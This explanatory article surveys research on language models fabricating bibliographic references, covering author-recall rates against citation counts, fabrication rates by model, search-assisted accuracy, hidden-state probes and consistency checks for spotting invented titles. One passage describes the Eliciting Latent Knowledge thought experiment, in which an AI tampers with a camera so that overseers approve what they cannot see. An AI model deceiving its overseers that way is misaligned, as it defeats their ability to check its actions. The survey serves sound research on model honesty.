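# Latent knowledge in language models and the references they fabricate

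## What would it mean for a model to know a reference that it gets wrong?

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Its weights retain enough about the published literature for it to write references on request, but many of those references are false. Some cite works that don't exist, and others give the wrong authors, year or identifier for a real work. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular assistants for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Without searching the web, each assistant gave a complete and plausible title. Between them they named three different universities and three different years, and none of the titles or years was correct.

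A wrong answer does not establish that a model lacked the information, though that is the obvious explanation. People often fail to recall a name but recognize it immediately in a list. Testing whether a model that writes a false reference still holds the true one requires experiments, and researchers must first agree on what "holds" means.

### How a model writes a reference

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it emits them one at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the request and everything it has written so far. The software then picks one, either the likeliest or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. That token joins the text and the computation runs again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

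P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

The model never opens a bibliographic record. Its parametric memory is what it can produce from its weights alone, and a closed-book test withholds search tools and documents.

Each token a model writes constrains the next, so an early mistake can rule out the right answer. Suppose a model is about to name an author, and it gives "Andrew" a probability of 0.6 and "Alex" 0.4. After "Alex", it would write the correct surname with probability 0.9. After "Andrew", the probability is spread over many surnames, and the most likely one gets 0.3. The correct full name has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, while the next most likely name has 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Software that always picks the most likely next token still writes "Andrew", and any surname that follows will complete the wrong name. The model can decline to answer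 only if the words of a refusal are probable when the answer begins.

Many assistants now search the web before they answer, so closed-book results don't measure those products' error rates. But search does not guarantee a correct entry. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models their makers' search tools and asked for BibTeX entries for 931 papers; only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field. Accuracy per field fell by 27.7 percentage points from popular papers to recent ones, which they take as a sign that the models still rely on memory. Slow indexing of new papers probably explains some of the drop, and Rao and Callison-Burch give that explanation for the gap between 2025 and 2026 papers.

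One real paper can illustrate both fabricated references and references with wrong fields. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), describes a system that sorts photographs by what they show. Its reference has several fields: title, authors, year, venue (the NIPS conference) and, for many papers, a DOI, which is a permanent identifier registered by the publisher. If a model cited "ImageNet Classification with Deep Hierarchical Neural Committees", the reference would be fabricated, because no such paper exists. If it gave the real title but listed other people as authors, dated the paper 2014 or supplied a DOI that leads elsewhere, the reference would have wrong fields.

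A model has made the wrong-author error with this same paper. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from 2024, to name one paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named the ImageNet paper, which Karpathy did not write.

Fabricated references usually contain recognisable elements. *CiteAudit* (2026) distinguishes titles that replace a technical term with a related one, titles that paraphrase a real one, and titles invented to suit a topic. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) adds author lists that recombine real surnames from the research area, and real venues paired with titles that never appeared there. Each part of the reference then looks right by itself, and only the combination is wrong.

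The line between a fabricated work and a misremembered one is partly a matter of convention. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) told their human annotators to accept a title that dropped the word "an" from its subtitle but reject one that dropped the whole subtitle. The pattern of errors across fields can help tell fabrication from misremembering. Rao and Callison-Burch found some entries in which title, authors and venue were all wrong, as if the model had switched to a different work, and others in which only one field was wrong, which shows that the model had at least identified the right paper.

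### Correctness and groundedness

A reference is correct if it agrees with the published record, and grounded if the training data support it. Grounded references are usually correct, but not always. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, give the example of a model with training data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer has been false since the 2024 Paris games, but it matches the training data. Similarly, if dozens of web pages in the training data had copied a wrong year for the ImageNet paper, a model that repeated the error would be reproducing its data accurately, and questioning it differently would not help to recover the right year.

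A model can also get a reference right without knowing it. It might make up a title that happens to be real, though Agrawal and colleagues report that this is rare. Lucky guesses are more likely with authors. A model could correctly attribute a neural networks paper from Toronto to Hinton without having seen the paper in training. A correct answer alone is therefore weak evidence that the model has stored anything about the paper.

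Groundedness is hard to observe directly because most developers don't release their training data. References make this less of a problem, which is one reason Agrawal and colleagues proposed them as a test case for research on fabrication in general. Publishers' databases hold a definite value for nearly every field, so a researcher can check an answer without relying on anyone's judgement. A paper that exists as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article has several correct entries, and a fair test accepts any of them. Titles are also specific enough that an exact match on the web is seldom an accident, and a title that isn't on the web was probably not in the training data either. There are exceptions. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) searched for a paper called "Is this tragic or comic", together with its author's name, and got 49.3 million hits for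 a work that nobody had cited.

The fields of a reference can also be tested one at a time. A researcher can supply the title and ask for the authors, or the reverse, and score each answer separately. Accuracy differs a good deal between fields. When Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct write fifteen references at a time from memory, it got 40.2% of the titles and 13.1% of the author fields right. Researchers can therefore replace the vague question of whether a model knows a paper with narrower ones, such as whether it knows who wrote a paper whose title it can already produce.

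### Latent knowledge and three readings of "the model knows"

Latent knowledge is correct information that a model holds in some usable form but does not express in its ordinary output. The term became common through a problem in AI safety. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible action, and humans approve those whose predicted pictures look good. Some of those actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The system must somehow represent the tampering to predict the resulting picture, but the picture does not show it. The problem is how to train the system to report what it represents.

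The natural plan is to train the system on easy cases, where humans are sure of the truth, and hope that it stays honest on hard ones. Christiano and colleagues object that two different reporting mechanisms would do equally well in this training. One translates the system's own picture of events into human terms, and the other predicts what a human would believe after watching the video. Their reports differ only when the video misleads the human, which is when the human most needs an accurate report.

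Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to language models in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They searched the models' internal activity for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive opposite truth values, without using human labels or the models' own answers. The yes-or-no answers they obtained this way were 4% more accurate on average than those from direct prompting, across six models and ten sets of questions. References are much easier to study than the vault, where nobody can check the report. Anyone can look up who wrote a paper, so the researcher has the right answer and only needs to find out whether the model has it too.

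Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) say in *Inside-Out* that the literature lacks a well-defined notion of knowledge for language models. Saying that a model "knows" a reference can mean at least three things.

It may mean that the model's weights link the ImageNet title to Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, but the model makes an error when it writes the reference. Gekhman and colleagues found some support for this reading by asking three open models questions such as who wrote a given book. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from each model. In 9% of the questions, a score computed from the model's internal states ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had never written the true answer in those 1,000 attempts.

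It may mean only that the model holds a signal that its answer is invented. This signal need not include the right answer, and there is none when the work does not exist. The Karpathy example seems to fit this description. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote refusal by default and others, tied to familiar names, that switch the refusal off. Karpathy's name weakly activated the familiar-name features, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model eventually declined to answer. Because the intervention produced a refusal rather than a paper Karpathy had written, it is evidence about whether the model registers that it doesn't know, but little evidence about whether it had stored a correct title.

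The model may instead infer a plausible answer from the topic, the period and the usual names in a field. GPT-4 made up the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. Agrawal and colleagues asked it three separate times who wrote the book, and each time it named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The answers agreed perfectly, as answers from memory would, even though the book doesn't exist.

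If the model holds the right answer, a better prompt or a different way of choosing tokens might bring it out. If the model has only a warning signal, the best it can do is decline to answer. If it infers the answer from cues, pressing it may only produce the same guess with more confidence. That guess will work well enough for a field's standard textbook but badly for a minor paper by unexpected authors.

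A single result often has more than one possible explanation. Suppose a model cannot say who wrote an obscure chemistry paper but picks the right author list out of four. It may recognise the list, or it may notice that the other three contain people who work on something else. Zhong and colleagues ran a test of this form and then repeated it with harder wrong lists, including some that contained a real collaborator of the first author. More than one explanation can also apply to the same reference, as when a model remembers the first author and fills in the rest with that author's usual collaborators.

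### Hidden states, probes and AUC

Outputs alone will not always separate these possibilities, and much of the evidence comes from inside the model. A model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, which it revises at each layer. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct has 64 layers. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, and it depends on the preceding text as well as the token itself. The hidden state at the end of a claim about who wrote a paper may therefore contain information about whether the names fit the title.

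Researchers read such information by training a probe, a small classifier or regression that takes a hidden state as its input. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The researchers give the model a question followed by a correct answer, then the same question followed by a wrong answer, and record the hidden state of the last token each time. They then fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. They do this for every layer and keep the layer that performs best on a development set. The probe is deliberately simple, so if it can tell right answers from wrong ones, most of the computation needed to do so probably happened in the model.

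A probe's correct judgment may not show that the model knows a reference, because the probe also learns from its training examples. If those examples include the ImageNet paper's author list labeled "correct", the probe could supply that fact itself. Gekhman and colleagues therefore require that the probe never train on the facts it will later judge. Researchers also disagree about how much probes reveal beyond the model's ordinary output: the full title of *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) ends with "Mostly Not".

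The usual measure of a probe is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe scores three true references at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones at 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a true reference with a false one. The true reference at 0.9 outscores all three false ones, and those at 0.7 and 0.4 each outscore two. The probe therefore orders seven of the nine pairs correctly, so its AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order counts, so halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged.

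A high AUC doesn't show what the probe has detected. If the three true references in the example were to famous papers and the three false ones to obscure papers, a probe that detected only fame could score very well. But it couldn't tell whether Krizhevsky or Karpathy wrote the ImageNet paper, because the title is equally famous in both cases. This is a real concern because Zhong and colleagues could estimate a paper's citation count from hidden states before the model had written a single author. To show that a model encodes the right answer, a researcher has to compare rival answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues did in their measure of hidden knowledge.

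## Which references do models recall correctly, and which do they get wrong?

Models recall famous papers far better than obscure ones. The largest test of this used real titles, so a correct answer always existed. Zhong and colleagues drew ten million records at random from the Open Academic Graph, a 2019 catalogue of scholarly publications, and added citation counts as of September 2025. They removed books, patents, non-English titles and records that did not match a second database, which left 1.92 million journal and conference papers. Most of these papers are obscure; the median has seven citations, and 36.9% have two or fewer.

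Zhong and colleagues sorted papers by discipline (eight of them) and citation count (13 bins, from 0–2 citations to more than 4,096), then took up to 100 papers from each combination, because a simple random sample would have contained almost no famous papers. For each of the resulting 9,108 papers, they gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the title and year and asked for only a list of authors. A name counted as correct if the surname and first initial matched the record.

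### Author recall and citation counts

An author list can go wrong in two ways, since a model can name people who did not write the paper and leave out people who did. The main measure in this test, the Jaccard error rate, counts both:

error = (wrong names + missed authors) / (correct names + wrong names + missed authors)

If a paper has three authors and the model names four people, two of them correctly, it has given two wrong names and missed one author. The two lists contain five different people, so the error is 3/5 = 0.6. A perfect list scores 0, and a list with no correct name scores 1. The measure penalizes short answers heavily. A model that correctly names one author of a five-author paper and then stops has an error of 0.8, even though it gave no wrong names.

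For papers with at most two citations, the error was above 0.98 for all three models. It fell as citations rose, and for papers with more than 4,096 citations it was 0.36 for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table below uses a simpler measure from the same test: the share of names each model gave that were wrong, averaged over the three models.

| Citations | Papers in the full dataset | Share of names that were wrong |
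|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 708,267 | 98% |
| 5–8 | 185,875 | 98% |
| 33–64 | 204,806 | 93% |
| 129–256 | 54,789 | 86% |
| 513–1,024 | 6,232 | 70% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 1,783 | 58% |
| 2,049–4,096 | 508 | 48% |
| More than 4,096 | 178 | 24% |

The good results at the bottom of the table cover very few papers. Only 178 of the 1.92 million are in the top bin. Fewer than one paper in 200 has more than 512 citations, and even for papers with 513 to 1,024, the models got seven in ten author names wrong. For the typical paper, models answering closed-book get almost all the author names wrong.

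Factors other than citation count also affect error. In a regression that controlled for discipline, year, title length and number of authors, each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by about a third. But across individual papers, the rank correlation between citations and error was only −0.39 for GPT-4o and −0.47 for DeepSeek-R1, so papers with similar counts often had quite different error levels. GPT-4o's average error also differed between materials science (0.97) and physics (0.85), although the sampled papers in the two fields had similar average citation counts (266 and 297). Physicists often post free preprints, which may explain some of that gap.

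All these rates come from a prompt that asked for names and offered no way to say "I don't know", so a model with no relevant knowledge could only invent names. An assistant that can decline might give fewer false names, though ordinary training may also reward guessing. Zhong and colleagues did not measure how many of the errors would become refusals if the prompt allowed the model to decline.

### Author position and padded lists

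GPT-4o missed names late in an author list more often than the first name. Among answers with at least one correct author, it missed the first author in 41.7% of cases and the tenth in 70.5%. Last authors had no advantage, even though they are the senior researchers in many fields. Later names probably appear less often in text because writers often shorten a long author list to the first name or two and "et al.", which would explain the pattern.

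In every case counted in the 41.7%, GPT-4o named at least one true author of the paper but not the first author. It may have remembered part of the team, or it may have listed well-known people in the field and matched one by luck. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

The length of the lists gives better evidence of guessing. When a paper had a single author, the models named 2.5 people on average, of whom 2.3 were wrong. When a paper had eleven or more authors, they named 10.0 people, of whom 7.0 were wrong. The lists were longer for papers with more authors, but the difference was too small. Length also varied by discipline. For single-author papers, the models gave 3.1 names in medicine, where large teams are normal, and 2.1 in mathematics, where they aren't. A model that remembered these papers would have given one name in either field, so the models seem to have guessed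 from the title and general knowledge of the field.

Papers with more authors had slightly lower error rates. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to padding rather than to large teams being easier to remember, because two surplus names greatly lower the score of a single-author paper but hardly affect that of a paper with twelve authors. A long list is also more likely to include someone who belongs there.

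### Citation counts as a stand-in for training data

Citation counts matter here because they are a proxy for how often a fact appears in the training data. Zhong and colleagues could not inspect the training data of the models they tested, so they checked the proxy on two open collections of training text, one of 6.1 trillion tokens associated with the open model OLMo 2 and the other, RedPajama, of 1.4 trillion. For each of 6,048 papers, they counted how often the title and the first author's name occurred together. In the larger collection, the average count rose from 0.02 for papers with at most two citations to 661 for papers with more than 4,096.

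A few papers produce most of that rise. One paper with 37,453 matches accounts for about two fifths of all the matches in the top bin. The median count is zero in every bin below the top one, so at least half of the papers with 2,049 to 4,096 citations had no match. The search probably missed them because it depended on the exact form of the title, since works cited thousands of times are unlikely to be missing from six trillion tokens of text. When the researchers capitalised every word of each title, the average count in the top bin dropped from 661 to 18.

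The check therefore supports the claim that famous papers appear more often on average. It can't show whether a particular obscure paper was in the collection, because a count of zero may only mean that the title was capitalised differently. Neither collection is the one that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 or Claude learned from.

*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) found that GPT-4.1 reproduces the records of highly cited papers more accurately. Niimi had the model recommend five papers on each of twenty computer-science topics and looked up all 100 in Google Scholar. Nineteen did not exist. For the other 81, the similarity between the generated record and the true one correlated strongly (r = 0.75) with the logarithm of the citation count. Similarity was close to its maximum for papers with more than roughly 1,000 citations, and Niimi concludes that the model retains these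 papers' records almost word for word.

That seems to conflict with the table above, where most names were wrong for papers with 1,025 to 2,048 citations. Differences between the tests probably explain it. GPT-4.1 chose which papers to recommend, and presumably chose ones it remembered, while Zhong and colleagues chose the papers for their models. Niimi also scored the whole record, so wrong co-authors lowered the score only a little. One record scored 0.80 with the right title, year and first author but mostly wrong co-authors and the wrong venue. The figure of 1,000 citations comes from 81 records, one model and one discipline, so it is weak evidence of a general threshold.

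### Whole references from memory

People who ask an assistant for references usually give a topic, not a title, so the model has to produce every field of each reference. Chen and colleagues tested nine open models this way. Each model wrote lists of 5, 10 and 15 references on 50 computer-science topics in eight citation styles, for a total of 108,000 references. The researchers checked them against OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, and passed doubtful cases to another model with web search. Two experts reviewed 200 of the labels and agreed with 93% of them.

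Every model was least accurate on authors, at every list length. In lists of fifteen references, the models got between 3.4% and 13.3% of author fields right, compared with 10.9% to 40.2% of titles and 21.5% to 40.6% of years. Between 0.4% and 8.0% of references were correct in every field.

Some of the author errors follow from invented titles, because a paper that doesn't exist has no correct authors. But Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct also got authors wrong for real papers. It got about three times as many titles right as author fields, so it gave the right authors for at most about a third of its correct titles. Authors are also harder to guess than years, since a model that guesses within the right decade will often get the year right, while an author field may need five or six particular names.

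Accuracy fell as the lists grew. The base version of Qwen3-30B got 57.1% of titles right in lists of five and 32.5% in lists of fifteen. Chen and colleagues also found that the first two references in a list were the most reliable and that accuracy dropped sharply from the third, which they interpret as the model running out of its most reliable memories. Longer lists still contained more correct titles, about five in a list of fifteen compared with three in a list of five, but the number of false titles rose from about two to about ten.

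Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's accuracy on titles varied by topic, from nearly zero on some to over 90% on others. Error rates in each field of the reference differed by less than four percentage points between prompts asking for APA, IEEE and Vancouver format, and none of the differences was statistically significant. So the difficulty seems to lie in the content of the fields rather than their arrangement.

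In lists of fifteen references, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 53.5% of DOIs right, while no other model exceeded 30% and one got only 6.4%. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct also did better on DOIs than on titles, which is puzzling because a DOI is an arbitrary string and should be harder to recall. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model has memorised an unusually large number of exact identifiers.

The checking procedure might also explain the 53.5%. If a reference contained a DOI, the first step was to look it up in OpenAlex, so a DOI that belonged to a different real paper might have counted as correct. A model can easily produce such a DOI by accident. DOIs for arXiv preprints consist of a fixed prefix, a year and month, and a running number, and almost any number in the right range belongs to some paper. This explanation is a conjecture, and it does not account for why only one model benefited. Still,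 it is a reason not to treat the 53.5% as evidence of stored knowledge until someone checks how many of those DOIs lead to the paper in the title.

### Fabrication rates by model

Studies of fabricated references mostly count invented works, which are a different failure from author errors. In an early study, published in 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that don't exist. Those models are long out of date, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

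*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) recounts that work and gives newer rates for ten models without search. The models wrote 69,557 references in four fields of research. A program searched for each reference in three databases and scored it out of 100, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for authors and year. Naser counts a reference as hallucinated if it scores below 80 in the main results, or below 65 in a looser version.

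| Model | References written | Below 80 | Below 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
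| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The looser column is the better estimate of how many works the models invented. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found 71 of them to be real. References in that range make up 58.3% of those that the stricter limit labels as hallucinated, so more than half of the "hallucinated" references are probably to real works with some details wrong. Of 75 references that scored below 65, eight were also real.

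Author errors also have little effect on the scores. A reference with a perfect title, the right year and all the authors wrong gets 80 points and counts as confirmed. A model could therefore do well in this table and still do badly when asked who wrote a given paper.

By the looser count, these rates are not clearly better than GPT-4's 18% in 2023, although the topics, prompts and methods of checking all differ. Larger models did better than smaller ones within the Llama 4 and GPT-5 families. Newer models did not always do better than older ones. GPT-5-mini invented fewer works than GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 invented slightly more than Claude 3.5 Haiku. The GPT-5 models may have done better partly because they wrote fewer references, about half as many as the others or fewer. All ten models came out before the second half of 2026, and several are the small, cheap versions of their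 families, so the table is not a reliable guide to the strongest current models.

These rates varied by subject, as the citation results would suggest. Under the stricter limit, 26.6% of references in artificial intelligence and language processing failed, compared with 50.1% in structural engineering, where much of the literature is behind paywalls. All ten models did worse when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" work than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" work. Naser cites a similar difference between subjects from Linardon and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28 to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

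These rates are still much lower than the error rates for authors, partly because the models were free to choose what to cite and chose famous works. The references that Naser could verify had a median of 359 to 1,133 citations, depending on the model, while the typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100. A researcher who asks for references in general therefore mostly sees the works that models recall best.

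### References written with search tools

Search helps models most with obscure papers. In the BibTeX test by Rao and Callison-Burch, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash could search but were given only a paper's title and first author. In the low-citation group, where the median was between zero and seven citations depending on the discipline, the models listed all the authors' surnames correctly for 77.0% of papers. In the closed-book test by Zhong and colleagues, models gave almost no correct names for papers of this kind. The two tests used different models and scoring, and Rao and Callison-Burch supplied the first author, but these differences can hardly explain such a large gap.

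The models got 92.7% of individual fields right for popular papers, 82.0% for low-citation papers and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. The drop from popular to recent papers was 9.7 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 38.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93.2% to 41.4%.

The kind of error also changed with search. Across all fields, 10.1% were missing and only 1.8% contained an invented value, so references were more often incomplete than fictitious. The author field was among the most accurate, at 91.1%, though it was the least accurate in the tests by Chen and colleagues. This is partly because the main score checked only the first author's surname, which the prompt had already given. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname to match, author accuracy fell by 11 points. A third of the entries that failed this stricter check were for the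 right paper but had a shortened author list.

Rao and Callison-Burch did not run the same prompts without search, so we can't tell exactly how much of the accuracy came from the web. However, GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 of the entries, 48 of them for popular papers, and still got 85.1% of their fields right. It evidently recalls a good deal about well-known papers, but because the model itself determined when to search, those 49 entries are probably for the papers it recalls best.

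### Invented references in published papers

Some invented references appear in published papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched bibliographic databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and measured how far the share with no match had risen above its level before ChatGPT. From data up to August 2025, they estimate that 146,932 invented references entered four large collections of papers that year. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked papers from three leading language-processing conferences and found at least one invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 and in 275 from 2025. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites figures from Topaz and colleagues showing that the share of biomedical papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Automated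 counts can be much too high, however. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, withdrew an earlier finding that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers could not be traced. Most of those failures occurred because software garbled the text of PDF files, and a check of the papers' source files found a fabrication rate of 0.14%. None of these figures measures how often models invent references, because authors catch some of the false ones and write many references themselves.

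### Absent knowledge and inaccessible knowledge

Across the tests, models without search do well on famous works and badly on the rest. This suggests that they know the famous works, but recall tests can't establish that they don't know the others.

Suppose two models each name the right authors for the same 2 out of 100 obscure papers. The first model's training data included none of the other 98. The second model's training data included each of them once or twice, which raised the probability of the right surname from one in a million to one in a hundred. A more common name is still more probable, so the second model writes that name instead. The two models have the same error rate, but only the second holds information about the 98 papers that a different kind of question might bring out.

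A rise in accuracy with citations could mean that a model stores only what it has seen often, or that it stores nearly everything at least faintly but can produce only what it has stored strongly. Recall should improve with prevalence in either case. Knowing which papers a model had seen would help, but the corpus search by Zhong and colleagues returned zero for most papers, including many that were surely present. Even a reliable count would show only that a model had been trained on text about a paper, not that it had retained any of it.

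For papers with at most two citations, GPT-4o got about 2% of the names right. These correct names are equally ambiguous, since some may be real memories and others lucky guesses, and Zhong and colleagues did not measure how often guessing would succeed. To look for knowledge that GPT-4o had failed to recall, they gave it the same 9,108 papers again as a multiple-choice test.

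## Does a model notice that a reference it wrote is invented?

Testing whether a model can tell its invented references from its real ones is easier than testing whether it knows the right answer when it gives a wrong one. Agrawal and colleagues ran the easier test in 2023 and published the results in 2024. They asked models further questions about references the models had already written, without giving them a search engine or database. Those models are now several generations old, but the experiment is still the natural place to start.

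### A thousand titles from each model

Agrawal and colleagues drew 200 topics at random from the 543 in a standard classification of computer science. For each topic they asked six models to list five existing references, titles only, which produced 1,000 titles per model. They then searched the web for each title in quotation marks. They counted a title as invented if the search returned no results, and as real otherwise. As a check, four computer scientists labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand. One agreed with the search results on every title, and the other three agreed on 99.

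| Model | Share of titles invented |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 59.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.3% |
| GPT-3 | 73.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 76.7% |

The labels contain a few errors. The search engine counted ChatGPT's title "Quantum entanglement for secure communication" as real because a news headline used similar words. It counted GPT-4's "Intellectual Property Law and Policy in the Digital Economy" as invented, although a later manual search found a work with that exact title. Since the experts' labels matched the search engine's almost every time, such errors are probably too rare to matter much.

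### Direct and indirect queries

A direct query means asking the model whether a reference exists. Agrawal and colleagues wrote three versions because chatbots can lean towards one answer when a question comes without context. One contained only the question, another added that a language model had generated the reference, and the longest also included other references for comparison. They put each version to the model ten times and used the share of answers containing "yes" as the score.

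An indirect query asks for a detail of the reference instead. In three separate sessions, so that no answer could influence the next, Agrawal and colleagues asked the model who wrote the paper. They took the idea from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions. Two witnesses who are inventing a story can easily both say yes to "Was the suspect holding a gun?" but will struggle to give matching descriptions of what the suspect held. Likewise, a model that has learned who wrote a paper should name the same people each time, while one that is guessing has many plausible names to choose from.

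The same model then compared the answers two at a time and estimated how far the names overlapped, from 0 to 100%. If an answer listed no authors, the overlap counted as 0%. The score for a title is the average over the three pairs. Suppose two answers name Smith and Jones, and the third names Smith and Brown. The matching pair overlaps by 100% and the other two pairs by 50% each, so the score is (100% + 50% + 50%) / 3 ≈ 67%.

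The paper illustrates the two kinds of query with the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". When asked directly, the model said this reference existed. When asked who wrote it, the model named Mark Braverman and three others in one session, Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in another, and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another. No name appeared twice. Rao and Yehudayoff did write a textbook with nearly the same title, *Communication Complexity and Applications*. If all three sessions had named them, the title would have received a perfect score.

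### Using the score as a filter

To use the score, someone has to set a threshold and keep only the titles that reach it. The share of kept titles that are inventions is the false discovery rate. The appendix to the paper lists indirect-query scores for 30 real and 30 invented titles from GPT-4, which is enough for a rough calculation. With a threshold of 0.5, 21 of the real titles pass and so do 3 of the invented ones. If those rates (70% and 10%) held for all 1,000 titles, of which 532 were real and 468 invented, the result would be:

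real titles kept = 0.70 × 532 ≈ 372

invented titles kept = 0.10 × 468 ≈ 47

false discovery rate = 47 / (372 + 47) ≈ 11%

The filter would reduce the share of invented titles from 46.8% to about 11%, but would also remove 160 real titles. A threshold of 1 would reduce the share to about 4% and remove 195 real titles.

These pass rates are only illustrative. With a sample of 30, the true share of inventions that pass could plausibly be from 2% to 27%, which would put the false discovery rate between 3% and 25%. That rate also depends on how often a model invents titles. GPT-3 invented 73.6% of its titles, so a filter with the same pass rates would leave a set in which 28% were invented.

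### Which queries worked, and on which models

On GPT-4's full set of titles, the indirect query had an AUC of 0.878 and the plain direct query, the best of the direct ones, had 0.887, so with either method a real title outscored an invented one nearly nine times in ten. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the indirect query did better than any direct query.

Averaging the direct and indirect scores gave the best AUC on every model. This makes sense if the two methods fail on different titles, as the paper's examples suggest. When asked directly, a model tends to accept plausible titles, such as a survey of a topic that nobody has surveyed, but it may name different authors each time it is asked who wrote the survey.

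None of the methods worked well on GPT-3 or on the two smaller Llama 2 models, and the results were worst for the smallest. The experiment doesn't show whether these models knew less about the literature or were bad at comparing their own lists of names, which each model had to do as part of the scoring.

### Consistent answers about books that don't exist

The indirect query fails when the title suggests an author. In all three sessions, GPT-4 attributed its invented operations research textbook, mentioned earlier, to the real textbook's authors. It also invented "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization" and, in two of three sessions, attributed it to John W. Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*. Another invention, "Enterprise Modeling: Tackling Business Challenges with the 4EM Approach", has a title similar to that of a real book on the 4EM method, and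 it scored a perfect 1.

Most invented titles that resemble a real one do not have this effect. Agrawal and colleagues found a similar real title for 12 of GPT-4's 30 invented titles, and 10 of those 12 scored zero. The failure seems to require a real title that the model strongly associates with particular people. The topic alone may sometimes be enough, since "Digital Decisions: The Intersection of e-Government and American Federalism" scored 0.78 even though the researchers found no similar title.

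Real works can also look invented. Nine of GPT-4's 30 real titles scored below 0.5, and eight of ChatGPT's scored zero. Agrawal and colleagues explain that a model can produce a real title without having its authors stored in its weights. Generic titles may be another cause. Several books can share one, so different answers could all be right.

The test probably understates this problem. The models chose which references to list, and the real titles in GPT-4's sample are mostly well-known books such as *Database System Concepts*. In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, newer models got nearly all the authors wrong for papers with at most two citations. Unless the models gave the same wrong names in every session, the indirect query would classify most such papers as invented. The AUC of 0.878 therefore mainly measures how well GPT-4's answers separate invented references from well-known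 works. The filter would remove much of a list of obscure papers.

### Agreement is not accuracy

The indirect query compares the model's answers with one another, not with the published author list, so a model that gives the same wrong authors three times gets a perfect score.

A little arithmetic shows what the score does measure. Suppose the model gives each possible author list i with probability p(i). The chance that two separate sessions produce exactly the same list is:

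P(agreement) = p(1)² + p(2)² + p(3)² + …

If a model gives one list with probability 0.9, the chance that two independent answers agree is at least 0.81. If twenty lists are equally likely, the chance is 20 × 0.05² = 0.05. The chance of agreement depends only on how concentrated the model's answers are, not on which list is correct. The answers can be concentrated because the model has learned a fact or because the title makes one guess much more likely than the rest.

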